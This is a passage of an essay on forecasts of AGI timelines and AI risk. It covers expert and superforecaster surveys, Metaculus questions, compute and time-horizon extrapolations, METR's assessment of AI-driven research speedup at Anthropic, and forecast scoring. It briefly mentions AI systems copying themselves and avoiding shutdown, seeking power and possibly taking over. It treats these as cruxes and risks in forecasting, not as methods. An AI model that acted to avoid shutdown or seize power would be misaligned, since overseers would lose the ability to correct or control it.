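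The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and a single subject. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, covers eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven concerned experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and others in effective altruism had recommended the concerned experts. At the start, the median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.10% among the sceptics and 25% among the concerned group. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on reading, writing and video calls, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The medians ended at 0.12% and 20%, and many of those who changed their forecasts said the project's arguments weren't the reason.

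Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so lack of understanding doesn't explain the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore asked participants to look for cruxes, events that would change their estimates, most of which could be checked by 2030. A crux is good if a participant's estimate of the risk would differ greatly depending on whether the event happens.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown without help. A positive finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations more than theory, and the lack of one would reassure the concerned group. But learning the answer was expected to close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair. The concerned group's other top cruxes were mostly about progress in alignment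 research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and AIs actually seeking power. Near-term economic effects, though often debated, mattered little to either side. Both sides were influenced more by whether their own peers changed their minds.

One reason not to expect large changes in a sceptic's estimate is arithmetical. A consistent person's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Someone at 0.1% can therefore give at most a 1% chance to learning something that would move her to 10%, because 1% × 10% is already 0.1%. Rosenberg and colleagues also argue that if one question could settle the dispute, the two sides would already disagree less.

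Most of the disagreement concerned what happens after powerful AI exists. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (the median probabilities were 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group). But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics expected this in 2450. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group a 40% chance to at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, a large fall in population and widespread misery. These estimates are close partly because the question covered a much broader set of outcomes than existential catastrophe.

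Rosenberg and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to differences in worldview. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinctions of large mammals that followed humans' arrival on most continents. The concerned group was also more willing to trust arguments with many steps. Nobody checked whether they also trust such arguments about other subjects. If they don't, this part of the disagreement is about AI rather than a general difference in worldview.

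### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Both of those projects ended before GPT-4 had been out for a year. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute plans to survey monthly for three years. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and superforecasters, with members of the public for comparison.

The eighth wave, from April and May 2026, included a question about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. To avoid arguments about whether this has happened, the question asks when most LEAP panellists will agree that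 it has. The median expert gave an 80% chance that they will agree before 2100 and, if they do, a median date of 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Without that assumption, the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 50%), and the probability doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

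The institute also repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. Panellists used a scale by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which level 7 is a technology of the decade (credit cards), 8 of the century (electricity), 9 of the millennium (agriculture) and 10 of the epoch, comparable to the rise of humans. These are the mean answers of people who took part both times:

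| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Superforecasters changed their forecasts about twice as much as experts did and have nearly caught up with them. In the full spring results, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, and the superforecasters' figures were almost identical. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer over nine months of rapid AI progress. The scale measures the size of AI's effect, not whether it will be good. On a separate question, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years.

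In the ninth wave, which closed on 10 June 2026, the institute asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. According to its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, with AI remaining a capable assistant, and 10% if it is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both mental and physical work. For a much smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. The tenth wave covered benefits, such as longer lives.

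Combining the 2% and the 10% into one overall risk requires a probability of rapid progress, and LEAP's record on this point is poor. In 2025 the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025) showed that the survey had instead asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description when 2030 came. A respondent who gave rapid progress no chance, but expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" anyway, would have answered 23%. The institute corrected its report.

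### Metaculus and the meaning of its AGI date

Many news stories about "forecasters" and AGI rely on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions. Each user draws a probability curve over possible dates. The site combines these into a community curve, giving newer forecasts more weight, and the date people quote is the curve's median. That date reflects the opinions of everyone who chose to answer. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) distinguishes it from the forecasts of the site's paid professionals, who have done better.

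In November 2026, the community median on the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* was 15 April 2030, with about 1,900 forecasters. The median had also been April 2030 in early 2025, but it moved to October 2033 by that autumn. In a snapshot from earlier in 2026, the median was November 2030, with quartiles of March 2028 and October 2036.

The question resolves only if a single system can do four things. It must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it. It must assemble a detailed model car or something equally difficult. It must average 90% on MMLU, which has exam questions in many academic subjects, with no subject below 75%. And it must solve 90% of the problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, on the first attempt.

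Critics object that a system could meet criteria like these and still be unable to do most people's jobs. They are clearly right about the exams, since nobody's job consists of multiple-choice questions. None of the four tests requires a system to run a project for months or learn a new role. But the exams probably won't determine the date, because the question resolves only when a system has met the hardest criterion. The hardest may well be the model car, which many definitions of AGI, including LEAP's, would not require. The criteria are therefore too easy in some ways and too hard in others, and these errors may not cancel out.

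An easier Metaculus question, about "weakly general" AI, shows how odd the results can be. Its criteria include a weaker Turing test, a good score on the mathematics part of an American school exam, and exploring every room of the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play. The Decoder once reported that the median forecast had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. January 2026 passed without a resolution. In February, according to Blockchain News, the business professor Ethan Mollick counted only the video game as unmet. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) had argued that the Turing test was the hardest part, because only there does somebody actively try to make the machine fail. To resolve the question, someone also has to run all the tests on one system and announce the result, and AI companies have little reason to spend time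 on an old video game.

Metaculus users don't seem to treat weakly general AI, general AI and superintelligence as successive stages. In the snapshot from earlier in 2026, the median date for weakly general AI was September 2027, and the median wait from there to superintelligence was 28 months. Adding the two gives January 2030, ten months before the site's date for general AI. Medians don't strictly add up, and only 357 people had answered the question about the wait, so individual forecasters may not have contradicted themselves. The later date for general AI probably has a lot to do with that question's requirement that the system be able to assemble a model car.

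The gap of roughly two decades between the Metaculus and LEAP forecasts is harder to interpret because both the definitions and the forecasters differ. LEAP's definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation and sets a limit on cost, so a later date makes sense. But Metaculus forecasters are self-selected, unlike LEAP's experts, and people who expect AGI soon may be more inclined to forecast it. Asking the LEAP panel to forecast using the Metaculus criteria would show how much of the gap comes from the definition.

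## Models that project when AGI will arrive

The Metaculus and LEAP dates summarise what people believe, but a median doesn't show why it falls in 2030 or 2050. A model makes the reasoning behind its date explicit. The modeller picks a measurable property of AI, projects its growth, and calculates when it will reach the level that AGI requires. Past measurements constrain the growth rate fairly well, but the required level is usually a guess, and much of the disagreement between models comes from it.

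### The brain as a yardstick

The oldest of these models compare computers with the human brain. According to the AI Futures Project, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human-level intelligence by 2010, based on how many operations per second the brain performs. In 1999 he changed the date to 2040.

In her 2020 report on "biological anchors", Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a system with the brain's abilities. She assumed the brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, it performs roughly 10²⁴ operations in the 30 years (about 10⁹ seconds) a person takes to grow up and learn a profession, and her lowest estimate started from that figure. Her highest estimate counted all the computation in our ancestors' nervous systems over the course of evolution, around 10⁴¹ operations. Most of the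 others depended on how much training an artificial neural network of about the brain's size would need. Cotra weighted each estimate by how plausible she found it.

She then projected the largest training run that anyone would pay for in each future year, allowing for cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms. Halving the computation an algorithm needs has the same effect as doubling the hardware, so she combined hardware and algorithms into one quantity, effective compute. She took the chance of success by a given year to be roughly the total weight of the estimates that the year's largest run would satisfy. Her median date for AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution was about 2050.

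The lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of 10^17. If effective compute grew tenfold every three years (a round number for illustration), training runs would reach the evolutionary figure 51 years after the lifetime one. The forecast therefore depended heavily on the weights, which Cotra set by judgment.

In 2022 she moved her own median to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be sufficient, and that such a system might need less training. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. With Davidson's original settings, it gave 2040 for AGI. According to the AI Futures Project, the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data, because computing power and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson had assumed.

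### Extrapolating the time horizon

By 2025 forecasters could measure what AI systems were able to do, which was a better basis for projections than the brain. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, gives the same tasks to AI models, and fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve gives a 50% success rate.

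METR previously estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. In early 2026 it released Time Horizon 1.1, which added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons* puts the new pace at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024.

If the doubling time D stays constant, the time T until the horizon grows from its present length H₀ to a target H* is

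$$T = D\,\log_2\frac{H^*}{H_0}$$

If each doubling instead takes a fraction s less time than the one before, the time for n doublings is

$$T_n = D\,\frac{1-(1-s)^n}{s} < \frac{D}{s}$$

The total time can't exceed D/s, however many doublings the target requires. If the first doubling takes four months (D = 4) and s = 10%, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

The forecaster also needs an estimate of the current horizon to get a date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure, so any figure is rough. The table assumes a horizon of 16 working hours in December 2026 and counts 2,000 working hours in a year. If the starting horizon is off by a factor of two, the constant-pace dates move by only one doubling time.

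| Target horizon | Doublings needed | Every 7 months | Every 4 months | 4 months, then 10% less each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3.4 | late 2028 | early 2028 | late 2027 |
| 1 year | 7.0 | late 2030 | spring 2029 | summer 2028 |
| 3 years | 8.6 | late 2031 | autumn 2029 | late 2028 |
| 100 years | 13.6 | late 2034 | mid-2031 | mid-2029 |

Nobody knows which row is right. Kokotajlo, who relies on this trend more than most people, wondered in December 2025 whether a one-month horizon at 80% success would be enough for an Automated Coder or whether it would take 100 years. At a constant four months per doubling, the dates for those two targets are about three and a half years apart. (A horizon at 80% success is shorter than one at 50%, so a target at the higher success rate would take longer to reach.)

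If each doubling takes less time than the last, the projected date depends less on the target, but it also depends on s, the fraction by which each doubling time shrinks. With a first doubling of four months, the limit is 80 months away if s is 5% and 20 months away if s is 20%. The data can hardly distinguish such cases yet, because three doublings take 12 months at a constant four months each and 10.8 months if s is 10%.

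The AI Futures Project has a theoretical reason to expect doubling times to shrink. It argues that AI systems will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, which would make their time horizon infinite. A horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite. This seems right, but it implies only that doubling times must shrink at some point, not that they have started to, or that each doubling will be shorter than the last by the same fraction.

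Critics of the forecast behind *AI 2027* objected that if each doubling of AI's time horizon takes less time than the last, the end date barely depends on the current horizon, which is what METR measures. If the current horizon were one second instead of 16 hours, or 57,600 times shorter, a constant doubling time of four months would delay every target by more than five years. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, AI would still reach a one-year horizon in 36 months instead of 21. With Lifland's median inputs, switching from shrinking to constant doubling times moved the old model's date for a superhuman coder from January 2027 to September 2028.

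FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the AI 2027 timelines forecast, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected.

The recent pace may not last either. In 2024, companies began scaling up reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. They could quickly multiply the computing power used for this stage while it was a small share of the total, but they can't keep doing so once it makes up most of the total. *METR Time Horizons* expected this limit to slow the trend in 2026 or 2027, but still considered a median of three years to AGI reasonable. In December 2025, Kokotajlo gave the same explanation for the speedup and thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not.

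### Inside the AI Futures Model

A straight extrapolation leaves out the possibility that AI will change the speed of AI research. The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, is mostly an attempt to represent that feedback.

The model's central quantity is effective compute, which combines hardware and algorithms as in Cotra's model. Effective compute determines how good the AI is at coding and at research taste. Coding ability sets how fast a company can implement experiments, and taste sets how much it learns from each one. The model also includes the chips needed to run the experiments, since coding ability and taste are of limited use without them. The resulting research improves the algorithms, which raises effective compute, and the cycle repeats. Each improvement takes more research effort than the last because people find the easy ideas first, and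 this slows the cycle.

The model runs through this loop in three stages. The first stage ends with the Automated Coder, and the December version estimated when that would happen by extrapolating METR's time horizon to a guessed target. In the second stage, people still choose the experiments, and the company progresses faster as its AI's research taste improves. This stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). In the third stage, AI does all the research, and progress either accelerates towards superintelligence or is held back by a shortage of computing power.

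Which of the two happens depends largely on a ratio that the AI Futures Project calls b. If only research taste were improving, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take b times as long as the previous one. In the AI 2027 model, b was about 0.7. By the same formula as before, with s = 0.3, all future doublings together would take at most 3.3 times as long as the first, which is an intelligence explosion. In the new model, b is 1.2 with Lifland's median settings. Each doubling would then take 20% longer than the last, so better taste alone couldn't sustain the acceleration, although more computing power and better coding would still help.

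Changes of this kind made the new model much slower than the old one. Lifland's median settings now gave December 2031 for the superhuman coder, five years later than before, and the AI Futures Project attributes the difference to four causes:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI contributes less to research before the milestone | 2 years |
| New estimates, mostly about the time horizon | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
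| Research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour | 1 year |

The two-year item includes outright mistakes. The old model left out diminishing returns, so AI that doubled the speed of research would have doubled the rate of improvement forever. A bug also exaggerated how much AI would help along the way. Although the authors had published the old model with a detailed explanation, they took months to notice that it contained an assumption they didn't hold.

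### Three revisions in a year

The forecasts then moved back toward earlier dates. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, cut the estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland), because METR's revised trend was faster and new models had kept up with it. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

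These were the median dates for the Automated Coder:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

By August the forecasters had become dissatisfied with the time horizon as a measure. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says it is unclear which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. The forecasters now preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they extrapolated uplift minus 1.

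Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) = 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. Raising the target to 32, the full model's median, would add less than four months, so the projected date depends much less on the target than it did for time horizons.

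The method replaces an unknown target with a starting value that researchers can at least try to measure, but the forecast now depends much more on that value. METR had measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though it thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees put theirs at 4 in an internal survey in April. If Kokotajlo's other two numbers stay the same, a present uplift of 1.04 gives a date of spring 2030, and an uplift of 4 gives autumn 2027.

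A third method related AI companies' revenue to their models' capabilities, using a guess of how much revenue the leading company would have once it had an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date. But he had supplied the guesses for all of them, and according to the update, the forecasters may have subconsciously chosen inputs to fit their existing views. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if three people had each worked on one method. Lifland used the same model with his own inputs and adjustments, and his 90th percentile was October 2070.

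### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All these forecasts needed a good measurement of how much AI was already speeding up AI research. METR tried to make one from inside Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the speed-up were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

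METR's work lasted eleven weeks and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on training compute, staffing and the use of AI. It also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not try the models itself. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free AI usage. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

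The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025, its scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit about equally well.

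When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speedup, while other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

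Readers can't check most of the case for the 80% figure, which is the judgment of a small team. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. It said the information could help other developers go faster. METR did see the redacted evidence, so its judgment deserves more weight than the published graph alone would justify.

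The assessment also shows how a public statement can hide how close a figure is to a threshold. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private version of the same report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

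### Why a doubling implies a larger speedup for researchers

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress means researchers must have sped up by far more than twofold. She had no part in the assessment and worked from the public version.

Capabilities grow partly through bigger training runs and partly through better algorithms, and AI has mainly accelerated algorithmic progress. If the two contributed equally before, and hardware growth has not changed, the rate of algorithmic progress must triple for the overall rate to double (1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1). If algorithms contributed two thirds, their rate of progress must increase to 2.5 times what it was. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's share of it.

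Algorithmic progress in turn requires both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. She uses a simple Cobb-Douglas formula, in which progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute. With compute unchanged, making progress 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much effective labour.

Finally, faster progress uses up easy ideas faster, so the speedup in labour has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates a speedup of roughly tenfold, as though each researcher had ten days for every calendar day, and says that a much higher or lower figure is plausible. Her estimate is close to the staff's estimate of 12, which is somewhat reassuring, but neither number is precise enough for the match to mean much, and the square roots are an assumption. If AI capabilities keep improving from this point, researchers speed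 up further, and the naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

### How the forecasters reacted

Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a SAR to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In the update, they also gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI, which could automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028.

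They calculated that METR's figures implied an acceleration of 1.7 times due to AI alone. That is about 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale, since 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their August model, the most aggressive one, the chance of an acceleration that large by November had been less than 4%.

Someone who still trusted that model should have been slow to believe the new number. Suppose METR's result would be five times as likely if the true acceleration were 1.7 or more than if it were smaller. The 4% probability of an acceleration that large would rise only to about 17%. The forecasters shifted much further, which means they had lost confidence in the model. They looked for what had gone wrong with it but reached no firm conclusion.

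They therefore relied on several simple extrapolations, and also filtered the old model, keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Old model, only runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Linear extrapolation of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Research speedup gained per point of ECI | July or December 2027 |
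| Share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of self-reported uplift | mid-2028 |

The February date is the least convincing. It comes from the few simulations in which the acceleration happened to be large enough. In the median simulation of that group, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. If the acceleration had some other cause, those simulations are a poor guide. The date also moved later when the forecasters kept only simulations with a 1.2-fold acceleration in May. The other methods avoid this problem, but nearly all of them rely on evidence from the same company, so their agreement reveals little about whether that evidence is representative.

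Others moved in the same direction. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), a survey of the reactions, Mowshowitz put the chance of a SAR in 2027 at a little under 50% and thought people should have changed their minds months earlier. He also reported that Paul Christiano, who had written a well-known argument for slow takeoff, now thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026.

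Greenblatt's forecast looks more accurate when compared with METR's estimate from all developers' models. If the total acceleration is 1.4 and AI accounts for 80% of it, AI's part is 1.4^0.8, or about 1.3, which is at the top of his range. On that reading, he was right, and there was much less reason for anyone to move a forecast by years.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Later in November, OpenAI published a second piece of evidence, the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year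 after that, about seven times as fast.

This doesn't mean that AI is progressing seven times as fast, because loss leaves out everything a model learns in reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. In December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own falling loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He considers loss an excellent tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but acknowledges that it doesn't capture the effects of later training.

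The loss departed from its trend, but the broader measures of capability, ECI and METR's own MCI, did not. In a note of 5 December, METR suggested that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs, which could explain the discrepancy. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR offers this only as a hypothesis.

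The fall may also have a mundane explanation. A LessWrong user argues in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem, so the gains from two years of ordinary human research arrived at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. If this is right, the steep fall will end when those delayed gains run out.

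The published slopes allow a rough check. Nine months at the new rate lower the loss by about 0.12, while two missing years at the old rate account for only about 0.04. But the old rate covers years when OpenAI was struggling, so its normal rate was probably higher. The backlog may well explain much of the break, but these numbers aren't enough to tell whether it explains all of it.

### The case for slower progress

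In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, as Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close*. Sceptics' best arguments are against the inference that if AI speeds up research, the speedup will keep growing.

One possibility is that Anthropic's progress accelerated because it got its large gains from reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's progress on ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited AI coding assistants with that speedup, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but had a similar doubling in late 2025. If so, each company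 sped up once, and these speedups give no reason to expect another from either.

METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025 fits this explanation. Its view that AI accounted for most of the speedup by October 2026 does not fit it, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for that view. A further steepening of Anthropic's trend in 2027 would be evidence against nostalgebraist's explanation, since he predicts a steady slope at the new rate.

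Part of the acceleration may also have been a single jump. In April Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a more capable class of models. Another LessWrong user redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fits the scores well. The unreleased models make a jump alone hard to believe. But if the slope increased by a factor of 1.63 rather than 1.9, there would be less acceleration to attribute to AI.

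The hardest question is whether computing power will limit further gains. Cotra's formula sets no limit on how much extra labour can speed up algorithmic progress. With 100 times the labour, progress is ten times as fast, even with no additional chips. Real research may have a limit. Suppose that half of the time it takes to improve a model is spent waiting for training runs, which AI can't shorten, and that AI makes the other half ten times faster. Overall progress then speeds up by 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or 1.8 times, which is very close to what METR found at Anthropic. Even if AI cut the other half to no time at all, progress would only be twice as fast.

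A tenfold speedup of researchers and a near-doubling of progress are therefore consistent both with an acceleration that has barely started and with one that is almost over. The 50% figure is invented, and companies can rearrange their research to need fewer large runs. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This is probably the most important finding in METR's assessment for deciding between the two possibilities, but the details behind it are redacted.

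The evidence also comes mostly from tasks with clear answers. Benchmarks require tasks that a computer can grade, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. It is harder to grade a decision about which experiment should use a company's chips for a month. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs of such contributions. Kokotajlo named two human abilities that AI may still lack, learning continually on the job and learning from little data. He thinks AI may be able to automate research without either. If he is wrong, a company could automate nearly all of its coding years before it can automate the rest of its research.

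Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who expects slower progress, debated Kokotajlo on the Dwarkesh Podcast in late November. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Most of the same evidence fits both positions, because someone can accept that AI has doubled the pace of research at one company and still doubt that the doubling will compound, or that success in research will quickly carry over to every other kind of work.

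Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the difference between their probabilities is not huge, and that even 20% is high enough to require a serious plan. Their expectations for the coming year differ much more. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

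## How accurate the forecasts have been

Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts of superintelligence can't be scored yet. As Sarma and colleagues point out, forecasters can't be calibrated on AGI directly, so their track record has to come from nearer-term questions that have already been answered. There are now quite a few of these, and on most of them AI improved faster than forecasters expected.

### Scoring a probability

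A scoring rule grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. In 2022, the superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did that month. Their Brier score on that question is (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

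The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. The best possible score is 0, and worse scores are more negative. For the Olympiad, the superforecasters said 2.3% and score ln 0.023 = −3.8, while the tournament's experts said 8.6% and score −2.5.

The Brier and log scoring rules treat extreme forecasts very differently. If an event happens, someone who gave it 1% and someone who gave it 0.01% have almost the same Brier score (0.98 and 1.00), but their log scores are −4.6 and −9.2. Someone who gave it zero gets a log score of minus infinity, which no later forecasts can offset.

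Under either rule, a forecaster gets the best score on average by stating what she really believes. If the true probability is q and she says p, her expected Brier score is

$$q(1-q)+(p-q)^2$$

A forecaster's score on a question combines luck, which is the same for everyone who answers it, with her own error. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) uses this to show that score differences on shared questions measure relative accuracy, even though nobody knows the true probabilities.

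It takes many questions to tell a more accurate forecaster from a less accurate one. If the true probabilities are all near 50%, a perfect forecaster's Brier score will be better than that of someone who is always ten percentage points off by an average of 0.01 per question. But chance moves the gap on a single question by about 0.1 in either direction, so the perfect forecaster needs around 270 questions to have a 95% chance of being ahead. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) also concludes, from a model of whole tournaments, that 100 questions are too few to reveal differences in long-term accuracy. Most records of AI forecasts contain far fewer questions than that.

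### Most forecasts of AI's abilities were too low

The Persuasion Tournament has four resolved questions about what AI can do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probability that each group gave to what happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (academic exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
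| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by much more. If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But the sudden improvement of large language models caused all four, so the evidence in the experts' favor is much weaker than that.

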